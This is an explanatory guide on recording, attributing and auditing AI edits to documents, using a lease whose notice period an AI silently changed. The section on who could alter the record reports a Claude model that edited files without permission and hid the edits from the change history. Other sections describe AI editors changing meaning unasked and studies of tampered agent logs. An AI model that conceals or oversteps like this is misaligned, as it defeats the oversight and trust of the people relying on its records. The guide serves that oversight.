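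The bottom-right cell contains 2, so the longest shared sequence in this part of the sentence has two words. The software finds them by working back from that cell. The cell above it and the cell to its left both contain 2, so there are two equally good routes. Going up leads to "days notice" and going left leads to "the landlord".

If the software keeps "days notice", the AI appears to have added "the landlord", "thirty" and "written". If it keeps "the landlord", the AI appears to have added "thirty days written notice". Both results have four deletions and four insertions, so the method gives no reason to prefer either, and each program follows its own rule. Python's standard comparison library, for example, looks for the longest unbroken run of matching words, so it would keep "the landlord".

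Punctuation can make the result worse. If the software treats "days" and "days'" as different words, and likewise "landlord." and "landlord", the only match left among the last six words is "the", and the AI appears to have written the other five.

Under all of these settings, "thirty" and "written" appear as AI additions, and they are the two changes that could matter to a tenant. A cautious record would attribute those two words to the AI and describe "the landlord" as moved. It would also include both full sentences so that anyone who doubts the result can run a different comparison.

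Comparing only the drafter's first version with the final one gives a less ambiguous result. The longest sequence they share is "sixty days notice", which is one word longer than "the landlord", so there is no tie. But this comparison misses "thirty", which appeared only in an intermediate version. Each version therefore needs to be compared with the one just before it, even if that produces more ambiguity.

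### Why the AI's own summary is not enough

Asking the AI what it changed is less work than running a comparison, and some products summarize their changes automatically. Microsoft's *RM543241* (2025) describes Copilot recapping its actions after an edit, and Claude for Word can reply to a comment with a note on what it did. These notes help people navigate a long document, but they are poor evidence of what changed. The AI generates them in much the same way as its edits, so an error it misses while editing can also be missing from the note.

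DELEGATE-52, a document-editing benchmark that Laban and colleagues published in April 2026, shows the kind of errors a summary would have to report. It contains 310 test environments from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and subtitles. Each environment has a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require.

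The model makes each reversible change and then undoes it in a fresh session, so it can't look back at the original. The main test consists of ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits.

An ordinary comparison would have penalised harmless differences, so the team wrote scoring software for each domain. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, while rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms has no effect. The team also tried general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge. None explained more than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores, which is a reason not to let an AI decide whether two versions are equivalent.

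On average, the 19 models lost about half of the content, twice as much as the three best models. The table compares those three with GPT 4o, an older model.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

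Severe failures, meaning single round trips in which a document lost at least 10 points, caused at least 80 percent of the damage for every model. A document typically came through several edits nearly intact and then lost a large amount at once, so someone who checked only the first few edits could easily miss the severe failure.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly left it in place but made it wrong, as the AI did with "thirty". Readers can fairly easily notice a missing paragraph, and a word count might reveal it, but a wrong number is hard to spot and won't show up in a word count.

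Laban and colleagues counted a model as ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 were ready for Python programming, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready for only 11 of the 52 domains. Models did worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the unnecessary files raised GPT 5.4's main score from 71.5 to 77.8. When the team extended the test to 100 edits, every model they ran kept getting worse.

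Local changes to wording were easier for the models than reorganising a whole document, which is somewhat reassuring for the lease, where the edit tidies a single sentence. But the four models with file and code tools more often wrote out the whole file themselves than ran code to change only part of it.

No DELEGATE-52 scores appear to have been published for models released since the study. Newer models probably do better, given that OpenAI's best score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Microsoft has released the benchmark, so an organisation could test its own editor.

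The study didn't ask models to describe their changes, so it can't show how often a summary would leave out an error. Summaries are still unreliable as a record, because the tasks never called for this damage and a model can't report a changed number if it didn't register the change. "I tidied the sentence and improved the word order" would fairly describe most of the changes to the lease. Comparing the two texts finds "thirty" because the word appears in only one of them, and this will remain true however good the models become.

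### A procedure for capturing AI edits

These steps assume a document in Word, but most of them work in any editor.

1. **Save a copy of the human text before the AI edits it.** Work done outside the editor is the main problem here. If the drafter has already run the clause through a chatbot in another window, the "human" copy contains AI wording. Ask before saving, and keep the earlier text if it still exists.

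2. **Turn on Track Changes for everyone, then type a character to check that a mark appears.** Someone may switch tracking off later, or an AI editor may start in a mode that doesn't use it. Word's Lock Tracking option requires a password to turn tracking off, as Princeton Theological Seminary's *Tracked Changes* explains. The lock is itself a setting in an editable file, so it will prevent accidents but probably not deliberate tampering. In Google Docs, switch to Suggesting mode.

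3. **Select only the text that needs work, and save the instruction with the product and model names.** A narrow request such as "Fix the punctuation in this sentence and change nothing else" makes it easier to see when the AI has gone too far. Copy the instruction into a separate file straight away, because the chat history may not survive.

4. **Look at the size of the marks.** If a whole paragraph appears as one deletion and one insertion, the AI has replaced it, and the marks don't show which words are new. Reject the edit and ask for a smaller one, or keep it and rely on the comparison in step 6.

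5. **Save the AI's version before anyone corrects it.** This is the step that preserves "thirty". Save a separate copy with the tracked changes still in it, because a version history may not have caught this state and could later delete it. For a low-risk document, this copy and the one from step 1 may be all the record anyone needs.

6. **Compare the two copies with software.** Word's Compare function shows the differences as tracked changes and lets the user choose the name on them, so the AI's edits can carry the AI's name even if the editor used the drafter's. Read every change to a number, a date, a "not" or a "may". If the comparison finds a change that the original tracking missed, tracking was off for part of the work.

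7. **Label pasted text when it arrives.** Tracked changes show a pasted paragraph as an insertion by whoever pasted it, just as if they had typed it. If the text came from a chatbot, save the full answer and the instruction, and add a comment that names the source. Nobody can reliably add this label months later.

8. **Make the human corrections, save the final text and compare it with the AI's version.** Keep all the copies somewhere that doesn't delete old files automatically, and only then accept or reject the remaining changes in the working document. For the lease, the result is three sentences, two short comparisons and a note that says "Tidy this sentence".

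## Working out who wrote a passage that both changed

A complete edit log of the lease sentence would record who typed each character and when. Deciding who wrote the sentence would still require a rule for assigning credit from those entries, because the AI moved and deleted some of the drafter's words and the drafter retyped one of them.

### Three rules for one sentence

One rule credits each word to whoever last typed it. Another credits whoever first introduced it, even if someone later deleted and restored it. A more cautious rule labels the whole passage as mixed and keeps its history without crediting individual words to anyone.

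The final sentence is "The tenant may end the lease by giving the landlord sixty days' written notice." The drafter wrote ten of its 14 words at the start, and nobody moved or replaced them. The table covers the other four, assuming the log shows the AI making small edits.

| Rule | "the landlord" | "sixty" | "written" | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit whoever last typed it | AI | Drafter | AI | 3 words (21%) |
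| Credit whoever first introduced it | Drafter | Drafter | AI | 1 word (7%) |
| Label the span as mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | None given |

A plain comparison of the drafter's first sentence with the final one also attributes 3 words to the AI, because it counts "the landlord" as new. Software that recognises moved words attributes only 1 to it.

Both counts ignore punctuation. If punctuation counts, so that "days" differs from "days'" and "notice" from "notice.", the comparison credits the AI with 5 words (36 percent). If the AI regenerated the whole sentence, a program that applied the last-typed rule directly to the log would credit it with 13 words (93 percent), all but "sixty". Most people would probably reject that figure, because the drafter had already written 12 of the 13.

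The first-introduced rule seems fairer for wording, but it is harder to apply. Wikipedia researchers have worked on how to apply it for years because many people edit the same articles. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) traced 13.5 billion words from the English Wikipedia and stored, for each word, the revision that introduced it and every revision that deleted or restored it. If the software recognised the drafter's retyped "sixty" as the original word, its entry would show that it was introduced in version 1, deleted in version 2 and restored in version 3. "Thirty" would have an entry too, although it is no longer in the text.

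Most comparison programs fail to track moved text, according to Flöck and colleagues. Their own method attributed 95 percent of words correctly in tests, while an earlier one attributed about 50 percent correctly on a small sample. In *WPTokens*, Joubert (2026) records moves in the French Wikipedia as a separate kind of change, with another category for content that someone both moved and altered. That dataset tracks whole sentences, so it would miss a move within the lease sentence, but a separate category for moves is still useful here because "moved by the AI" describes "the landlord" better than crediting either party with writing it.

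### Why a share of words does not measure importance

None of these percentages shows that the AI once halved the notice period. The word "thirty" isn't in the final sentence, so it doesn't count toward the AI's share.

Each remaining word counts equally, regardless of how much it affects the meaning. Under the last-typed rule, "the landlord" adds twice as much to the AI's share as "written", although only "written" could matter to the tenant. If an AI added "not" to a thousand-word contract, its share would be about 0.1 percent.

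People don't seem to judge contributions by volume either. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) concludes this from earlier research on creative work with AI. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), the knowledge workers surveyed considered the quality of a contribution and their own values, among other things.

### Tools that show authorship span by span

In *CoAuthor*, Lee, Liang and Yang (2022) recorded 63 writers using GPT-3, an early language model, in 1,445 sessions. Their editor logged each insertion, deletion, cursor movement and suggestion with a time and a snapshot of the text, so anyone can replay the sessions. On average, the writers wrote 72.6 percent of the final text.

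That figure doesn't count ideas that writers took from the AI's suggestions, including suggestions they dismissed. Lee and colleagues used new names as a rough sign of such ideas. In the stories, 13 percent of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers reused 20 percent of those names in their own sentences. In one story, GPT-3 introduced a "Dr. John" and the writer made him part of the plot. A word count attributes those later sentences entirely to the writer.

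The team also measured how evenly the writer and the AI took turns. To calculate an equality score, they took the difference between the number of stretches of typing by the writer and the number of suggestions the writer accepted, divided it by the total, and subtracted the result from 1. Nine stretches of typing and three accepted suggestions would give 1 − 6/12, or 0.5. Averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.30, depending on the type of writing and GPT-3's settings. The score includes turns whose text later disappeared, and it doesn't measure how much each turn mattered.

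*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor that shows authorship while a person writes. Text pasted from GPT-4 turns orange and counts as AI-written. When the writer rewrites part of it, that part loses its colour and counts as human. This is essentially the last-typed rule, although writers can also mark text by hand as "AI-influenced". The researchers tried to detect AI influence automatically but found the methods too unreliable.

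Thirteen creative writers each wrote one story in HaLLMark and another in a plain editor, with 20 minutes for each. AI-written text made up 13.66 percent of the stories from the plain editor and 3.48 percent of those from HaLLMark, although the writers sent GPT-4 about as many requests in both. One writer said HaLLMark's display encouraged them to modify the AI's text. The study is small, but it illustrates a weakness of the last-typed rule, since a writer can lower the AI's percentage by retyping its sentences while keeping its ideas.

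Hoque and colleagues reviewed publishing policies and found that the Authors Guild limited AI-generated text to 5 percent but didn't explain how to measure it. The average HaLLMark story would meet that limit, at 3.48 percent, but would exceed it, at 6.47 percent, if text that writers marked as AI-influenced also counted.

iA Writer, a commercial text editor, offers a simpler display. As iA's *Authorship* explains, users choose the author of each passage they paste or select, and the program counts the characters for each author. Its makers published the underlying format as *Markdown Annotations*. It adds a block at the end of the file with a hash and the start and length of each author's spans. Leaving aside the apostrophe, the first-introduced rule would give these entries for the lease:

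```
@Human: 0,64 71,8
&AI: 64,7
```

The AI's span starts after 64 characters and covers the 7 characters of "written". That is 9 percent of the sentence's characters and 7 percent of its words. The positions will be wrong if someone edits the text in a program that doesn't update the block. iA Writer also removes the labels when it exports a document to Word or PDF.

Software developers have a similar format for code. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was still at version 0.1.0 in late November 2026. An Agent Trace record can link a range of lines to the AI conversation that produced them, identify the model, and label the lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both human edits to AI output and AI edits to human code. The record can also include a hash of the lines, which helps software find them after they move.

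*Agent Trace* (2026), an April assessment by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports early interest from development teams. It notes that git blame, a standard command for finding the latest change to a line, can't show whether a person or an AI made that change. Agent Trace can, but it still relies on finding the last revision to touch a line, so someone who changes only the line's spacing could hide its link to the original conversation.

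Lines are also a poor unit for prose, because a whole paragraph may be a single line in the file. The lease sentence would probably just be labelled "mixed", with a link to the conversation that began "Tidy this sentence". For someone investigating the notice period, that link would be more useful than an exact word count, provided the AI company hadn't deleted the conversation. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for storing such conversations.

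### Scoring human contribution from a prompt

Some researchers have tried to measure human contribution from just the prompt and the finished text. In 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a score based on how well a language model can predict the text. They reasoned that if the prompt makes the text much easier to predict, the person supplied much of the text's information.

The calculation uses surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text. Unexpected text has high surprisal.

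**Score = 1 − (surprisal with the prompt ÷ surprisal without the prompt)**

A text with a surprisal of 100 without the prompt and 40 with it scores 0.6, or 60 percent human. As expected, the score fell as people supplied less of an article, and it matched 96 percent of human judgments about pairs of texts.

Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, showed that meaningless codes could distort the score. They had seven models write articles from the titles of 300 news items and attached eight codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11", to each article. They then scored the same text with and without those codes in the recorded prompt. Including the codes raised the score for all 2,100 combinations of model and article, by an average of 32 to 51 points depending on the model. Codes of the same type but with different values had a smaller effect, and the difference of 16 to 29 points came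 from exact copying.

In a more realistic test, the prompt told the models to work the codes into their articles. DeepSeek V4 Flash's articles scored an average of 85 percent human when the scoring model had the full prompt, and 15 percent when it had the prompt without the codes. An AI company with a complete log and a teacher with only part of the prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same essay.

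The codes have this effect because the score weights each part of a text by its surprisal. Suppose an article has a surprisal of 400 and a score of 0.40, and the codes add another 100 with a score of 0.95. The combined score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, so the codes raise the human share by 11 points even though they add nothing to the story.

A news article with eight stray codes would probably make a reader suspicious, and the codes didn't raise the score of a complete human draft that the AI had only polished. Amin and colleagues also identify a problem with any method that uses only the prompt and the text. If one person writes a detailed prompt and another pastes in an identical one that an AI wrote, both must receive the same score. If the first person contributed 80 percent and the second nothing, a score of 40 percent is wrong by 40 points for each, and any other score is further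 off for one of them.

A better scoring model can't determine who wrote a passage that both a person and an AI changed, because the text doesn't contain the necessary information. The paper recommends relying on evidence of how someone produced the document, such as interaction logs and revision histories.

### Separating ideas from wording

In the peer-review experiment by Zou and colleagues, 82 to 91 percent of the sentences that AI models had polished made a point that came entirely from the human reviewer. When the models instead expanded a few of the reviewer's points, 7 to 27 percent of the sentences made a point that was entirely the reviewer's, and 69 to 86 percent combined the reviewer's point with something the AI had added.

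Recovering that division from the finished review is much harder. The team trained a classifier to ignore style, but its F1 score was only 66 to 68 percent on sentences that the researchers had rewritten as plain statements. On sentences in their original style, the classifier scored 96 percent when the sentences on either side had the same origin and 53 percent when they didn't. It seems to have relied heavily on a sentence's neighbours, which is little help when a person and an AI have both worked on the paragraph.

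The content of a point may be a better clue than its style. External knowledge, such as familiarity with earlier research, accounted for 28 percent of human points and less than 3 percent of AI points.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations instead of finished texts. Its system, CoTrace, uses AI models to split a user's goal into small requirements and trace each one to the messages that introduced or influenced it. In 638 conversations, the AI did 96 to 99 percent of the work of carrying out the goals but only 11 to 26 percent of the work of shaping them.

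The AI contributed a larger share of the specific requirements than of the overall goal, much as the lease AI, when asked to tidy, added a requirement for written notice. Users may not notice this. When ten participants saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. The sample was small, and CoTrace relies on AI judgments, although manual checks found them more than 90 percent accurate.

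### Hard cases

Publishers' rules can conflict with how the tools attribute text. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, which apply to self-published books, classify text that an AI created as AI-generated even after "substantial edits". HaLLMark would count the rewritten parts as human, so a chapter could appear mostly human-written in the editor and still need an AI disclosure at Amazon.

If someone accepts an AI's paragraph without reading it, they contribute no wording, ideas or judgment, which is a strong reason to call the paragraph AI-written. But they still chose to use it, and the label shouldn't let them avoid responsibility. The record should name the AI as the source of the wording and the person as the one who accepted it. Timestamps like CoAuthor's could show that they accepted it within a second. Responsibility for any harm is a separate question, as *When No One Owns the Judgment*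 (2026) also argues.

When an AI writes up a person's ideas, the record also needs two entries, one for the ideas and one for the wording. A reviewer who gives an AI five criticisms to expand into a review may reasonably object to the label "AI-written", since the criticisms are what an editor wants from a review. But the AI chose the wording, and Zou's results suggest that it probably added to the criticisms while expanding them. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) treats significant expansion or rewriting as drafting, and puts language correction in a separate class. That is a sensible way to classify the wording, though the reviewer can still claim the ideas.

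The word-based rules don't work for translation. An English lease and its French translation share almost no words, so a comparison would attribute nearly everything to the AI. One could accept that result, since a translator chooses every word and can get a notice period wrong, and Amazon requires authors to disclose AI translations. But readers don't usually think that translators wrote the novels they translated. Amazon asks publishers to credit both the translator and the original author, and the same approach works for AI.

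If a person then corrects the translation, the record should show that too. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) notes that translation researchers measure such corrections by the amount of text changed, the time taken and the mental effort. These measure how much work the person did, which can differ from how much of the text they wrote. For example, a translator might spend ten minutes deciding to leave a sentence alone.

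Most policies exempt grammar correction. Amazon doesn't require authors to disclose it, and the STM Association refers to its 2023 advice that disclosure is unnecessary. People have used spelling and grammar checkers for decades, and a list of every corrected comma would hide more important edits. But an AI asked to correct grammar may also change the meaning, as Claude Haiku did when it removed "perhaps" from a student's conclusion. An exemption should therefore depend on what the AI changed, not on what the user requested. It would cover the apostrophe in "days'" but not "written".

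### What to publish beside a percentage

Anyone who publishes a percentage should state the rule and the unit behind it and link to the changes. For the lease, the statement could read:

> The AI introduced 1 of the 14 words (7 percent). We credit each word to whoever first introduced it, even if it was later moved, and ignore punctuation. The linked record contains all three versions and the instruction to the AI.

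The link matters most because it alone leads a reader to "thirty". *CreditMap*, a proposed system for recording contributions to research, offers some support. In a test with 250 questions about who had done what, answers based on its full records were 94 percent accurate, compared with 68 percent for a list of roles and zero for a statement of whether anyone had used AI. The questions probably suited the system's records, but a yes-or-no disclosure clearly can't answer them.

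None of this settles copyright, which has its own test of human authorship. If the document is too confidential for a public link, a short description of the changes that affect its meaning is more useful than a percentage. For the lease, the description would be: "The AI added a requirement that notice be in writing. It also changed the notice period from sixty days to thirty, and the drafter changed it back."

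## Protecting the record from tampering and testing that it is complete

The lease's linked record contains three versions of a sentence and a short instruction. A tenant's lawyer would want to know whether anyone has altered those entries since the software wrote them, and whether the software recorded every change it made. Cryptography deals with tampering fairly well but does very little to show that the record is complete, which takes an audit.

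### Who could alter the record

| Who | Possible reason | What they can usually reach |
|---|---|---|
| The drafter | To blame the AI for their own mistake, or to pass off its wording as theirs | Their own files, including the names and dates on tracked changes |
| The employer | To hide that nobody checked a lease | The log, the deletion settings and often the signing key |
| The software vendor | To hide an error by its product | The log on its servers, and the code that decides what to log |
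| An AI agent with write access | To hide a step that its instructions ruled out | Any file that the user's account can change |

The last row has a precedent. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a way to edit files without permission and then kept those edits out of the change history. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million of the coding transcripts it monitored, and found none by the final version. An organisation can remove most of this risk by keeping the log in an account the agent can't write to.

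The employer is harder to guard against, because it normally runs the system that holds the log.

### Chaining the three versions together

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, calculates each hash from the previous hash, the entry's number and the entry's contents. The lease would produce a chain like this one, with invented hashes cut to six characters (real ones usually have 64):

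| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafter: "... by giving sixty days notice to the landlord." | 000000 | 7c1e04 |
| 2 | AI: "... by giving the landlord thirty days' written notice." | 7c1e04 | b93fa2 |
| 3 | Drafter: "... by giving the landlord sixty days' written notice." | b93fa2 | 41d86e |

Suppose an administrator at the software vendor wants to hide the AI's mistake and changes "thirty" to "sixty" in entry 2. Anyone can check the chain by recalculating every hash from the start. For entry 2 they now get e05b17, which doesn't match the stored b93fa2.

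The administrator can also replace entry 2's stored hash. Entry 2 then matches its stored hash, but entry 3 still lists b93fa2 as the previous hash. Updating that value changes entry 3's own hash from 41d86e to 9a2c55.

The rebuilt chain now passes every check, because nothing in it refers to the old version. The administrator had to recalculate two hashes here, and an ordinary computer could do the same for a chain with a million entries in a few seconds. A digital signature on each entry helps only if the administrator can't use the signing key.

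However, the rebuilt chain ends in 9a2c55, and the administrator can't make it end in 41d86e without restoring the original contents. A single copy of 41d86e kept where the administrator can't reach it would therefore expose the rewrite. The drafter could email it to the other side's lawyer when the parties sign.

An operator can erase confidential text later without breaking the chain if each entry's hash covers a fingerprint of the text rather than the text itself. aiAuthZ does this and stores the encrypted text beside the fingerprint. For the lease, erasing the text would leave proof that the AI made an edit at 10:14 but would lose the word "thirty", so the operator should keep the text for as long as the lease could be in dispute.

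### Lodging a hash outside the organisation

A trusted timestamp does the same job as emailing a hash to lawyers, but automatically, which makes it practical for thousands of documents. The firm sends a hash of the lease to a timestamp authority, which never sees the lease itself. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and time together, and returns them in a small file called a token. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) identifies RFC 3161 as the usual standard for these tokens.

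If a timestamp token from 10:16 on 1 December covers the hash 41d86e, the three entries existed in their present form by then, and possibly earlier. An administrator who rewrites the chain in June can also discard the token and request a new one. The new token would be dated June, but someone would have to notice that and ask why a lease from December has no earlier token.

A public append-only log makes tampering harder, because outsiders can check that nobody has removed or changed an entry. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which lists the certificates that websites use to identify themselves to browsers. It arranges its entries in a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then repeatedly combining the hashes in pairs until a single hash remains at the top. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, because each round of pairing halves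 the number left. Outsiders who keep old copies of the top hash can also check that the current log still contains everything in the earlier one.

If a firm combined all of a day's hashes in this way and lodged only the top one at midnight, an administrator could rewrite the lease entries from 10:14 undetected at any time before then. Lodging a hash every few minutes would leave far less time for tampering, with little extra work. The firm should also add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who obtained the hash of a one-word change could try "thirty", "sixty" and "ninety" until one matched.

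These methods are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to work by Haber and Stornetta on timestamping, and credits Schneier and Kelsey with a way to protect entries written before a break-in. In that method, the computer replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder can't forge earlier entries. The method doesn't protect against an administrator who controlled the computer from the beginning. Calling an internal log "append-only" doesn't help either. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that people who rely on a log that the operator runs still have to trust the operator.

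### False entries and missing ones

A hash protects whatever the software wrote, whether or not it is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a coding assistant called aider. They added a hash chain to its log, then made it leave the AI model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

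Entries can also go missing by accident. SWE-agent, another coding tool, saved incomplete logs in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. When it rejected a reply from the model, it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, and the log still looked orderly. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

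Careful reading is a weak safeguard against tampering. Researchers made one change to each of 115 logs and mixed the altered logs with the originals. The AI reader that best distinguished the two, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the originals. Three people also read each log and decided by majority, flagging 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the originals.

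*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system with hash chains and outside anchoring, protects the events that reach the recorder. It explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

Signatures can't show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof, which can be applied to leases. Two firms have identical logs with three correctly signed entries. At one firm, those were the only edits. At the other, the AI made a fourth edit that the software never logged. Any test based only on the log must give the same result for both firms, so a result of either "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong for one of them. The only safe result is that completeness can't be determined from the log alone.

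A second record kept by someone else can show whether a tool's log is complete and unaltered. Dai and colleagues placed their own logger between each coding tool and the AI model, then compared the two records. Entries found only in the outside record had been omitted from the tool's log, while entries found only in the tool's log had been invented or altered. With rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The AI company's stored copies also matched the outside record for all 708 model calls, which matters because an operator could rewrite its own outside record but not the company's copies.

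Those runs were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the figures may not carry over to documents, but the method should. For the lease, someone would compare the word processor's edit log with the AI company's record of the AI's replies. A reply containing "thirty" with no matching log entry would reveal an omission, and an entry labelled "AI" with no matching reply would suggest a false label. The comparison would have to be done before the AI company deleted its record.

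Both records still miss wording that the drafter retypes from a chatbot on another device.

### Records of the writing process

Some tools try to narrow that gap by recording the writing process, including pauses, revisions and pasted blocks. Draftback, for example, replays a Google Docs history in the browser. Grammarly Authorship, which works in Google Docs and Microsoft Word, labels each passage by its apparent source and also offers a replay. These records are usually more informative than a detector's score, but *Humanly* notes that many replay tools show typing and pasting without capturing the details of AI assistance.

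Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) tested Grammarly Authorship and found that it did well on honest work. The tool rated a genuine article 95 percent human, attributed 2 percent to a news story the writer had quoted, and marked the other 3 percent "unknown". It also recognised text pasted from ChatGPT, but it labelled an essay generated inside the document by Google's Gemini 100 percent "unknown". After Grammarly's "Humanize" feature reworded that essay, the headline figure became "75% Typed by a Human", although the small print listed the share typed by a person as zero.

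Grammarly corrected this within about a month. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) confirms that reworded text now appears under "Copied from a Source", labeled as AI-generated or rephrased with AI. In December 2025, text that Gemini generated in the document was still labeled "unknown", as was anything written before recording began.

Seven months before the test, Grammarly's head of education had said that the reports "can't be manipulated". That may have been true of a finished report, but the "Humanize" result was wrong from the start, and protecting it from alteration would only have preserved the error. The replay and writing time were better evidence than the percentage because they showed a whole essay appearing within a minute or two.

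Keystroke timing can also help distinguish composing from copying, because people tend to pause, go back and revise when they compose but type straight through when they copy. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, asked participants to answer questions unaided and then, in a second session, to retype or paraphrase ChatGPT's answers. The best models reached F1 scores of about 91 percent on retyped answers and 87 percent on paraphrased ones. People who judged the text alone scored between about 50 and a little over 70 percent.

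That is a real improvement, but the errors are still too common to justify accusing a student. The best model misjudged about 17 percent of the honest samples on the paraphrased set. If that rate held for whole assignments, a teacher with 30 honest students would wrongly suspect about five of them.

The models also performed poorly on typing data from collections they weren't trained on. One model, trained on two older collections and tested on the ChatGPT experiments, put nearly every sample in the same category. It misclassified 95 percent of one kind of sample and 1 percent of the other, but its F1 score was 72 percent. A school considering such a product should ask for both error rates, measured on students and keyboards like its own.

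The study assumed a controlled system with pasting switched off. Even in such a system, people or software can imitate natural typing, so a plausible typing record supports a writer's account but doesn't prove it. Some of the models did much worse against forged typing until the team trained them on examples of it.

### What happened when students showed their histories

Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, received a zero on an assignment worth 15 percent of her course grade after Turnitin's detector flagged it. *A new headache for honest students* (Holtermann, 2025) reports that Burrell's Google Docs history showed two days of drafting and revision. She sent the head of the department a 15-page PDF with time-stamped screenshots, and the university restored her grade. According to The New York Times, which first published the story, other students now make hours-long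 screen recordings of their homework.

Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI* describes how William Quarterman's university eventually cleared him. His Google Docs history showed him writing an essay over two or three hours, and his family showed that the AI detector also flagged the Book of Genesis and a speech by Martin Luther King. It's hard to know how much the history contributed to the decision.

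A family in Palo Alto, California, had less success. Their son's teacher allegedly made him rewrite an essay and lowered his mark to 65 out of 100, relying on a checker that rated the essay 76 percent AI. The father said he had supplied drafts, notes, timestamps and the revision history, and that the school stood by the accusation. The family sued and later dropped the case, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD’s claims their son cheated*.

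Reporters tend to write about students who look innocent, so these cases can't show how often a history settles a dispute. They suggest that a history helps only when the school has agreed to consider it. An advance rule on which records count and who will look at them would have helped all three students.

A missing history is also weak evidence of cheating. Joseph Reagle, a professor who required version histories, writes in *Reviewing students' version histories for AI* that 10 to 20 percent of his students forgot to provide a link. He found the policy a hassle but believed it reduced misuse of AI.

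Sharing a document's version history can expose the document to tampering. Kirtland Community College's *Using Google Docs to Detect AI Usage* tells students to give editing rights to anyone who has the link, so that the instructor can open the version history. Anyone who was forwarded the link could then change the essay, so students should keep a separate copy of what they submitted.

### The surveillance objection

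Many writing teachers dislike these records even when they are accurate. EdSurge's *Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories* (2024) reports growing complaints that the practice amounts to surveillance and violates students' privacy. In *When Algorithms Watch You Write*, Marc Watkins, who teaches writing, describes how he drafts, deletes, moves sentences between projects and sometimes asks an AI for a summary. He felt "entirely naked" just describing it. He worries partly that an honest but untidy process could look suspicious to someone with power over a grade.

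Potkalitsky, in *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer*, argues that tracking serves institutions' anxieties more than it serves students. Ujvari and Odeh (2026) studied Draftback in Palestinian universities partly for its teaching value, but they too call it a writing surveillance tool.

Supporters answer that the record protects honest students and can help them learn. In *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly*, Mills writes that she largely liked Grammarly Authorship when she tried it before launch, though she hoped for some changes. In the MLA's *What is process tracking* (2024), one professor compares process tracking to being asked about a childhood diary, and says some colleagues "love" it because it shows how students think.

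Grammarly now records automatically in its own document editor and lets the student decide whether to share the report. That is better than sending every keystroke to a teacher, but if most of a class shares its reports, a student who refuses will probably attract suspicion. Schools could reduce the pressure to share by asking for a record only after a specific concern arises, and by accepting a conversation about the work instead.

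Employers can avoid most of the problem by recording less. For example, a firm can show what an AI changed in a lease without recording how long the drafter paused before typing a word.

### Auditing for completeness

A firm that claims to log every AI edit to its leases can test the claim on a sample. Zhao recommends settling the terms of the test before anyone opens the records, much as auditors do before accepting an engagement.

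1. Write down the claim, the period, the records needed and who writes each one. For example: "Every change an AI made to a lease between January and March has an entry showing the old wording, the new wording and the time."
2. Get the list of leases from somewhere other than the log, such as the accounts department. A lease that never reached the log can't turn up in a sample drawn from it.
3. Have someone outside the drafting team choose 100 leases with a random number generator.
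4. Check each lease's hash chain, and compare its last hash with the copy lodged outside the firm.
5. Take the earliest saved text, apply the logged changes in order and compare the result with the signed lease. Any difference between the two means that a change has no matching entry.
6. Compare the log with the AI company's record, or with that of a gateway that all AI requests pass through. Look for replies without entries and for entries without replies.
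7. Report leases with lost records separately, and name the missing record. The cautious course is to count them as gaps.

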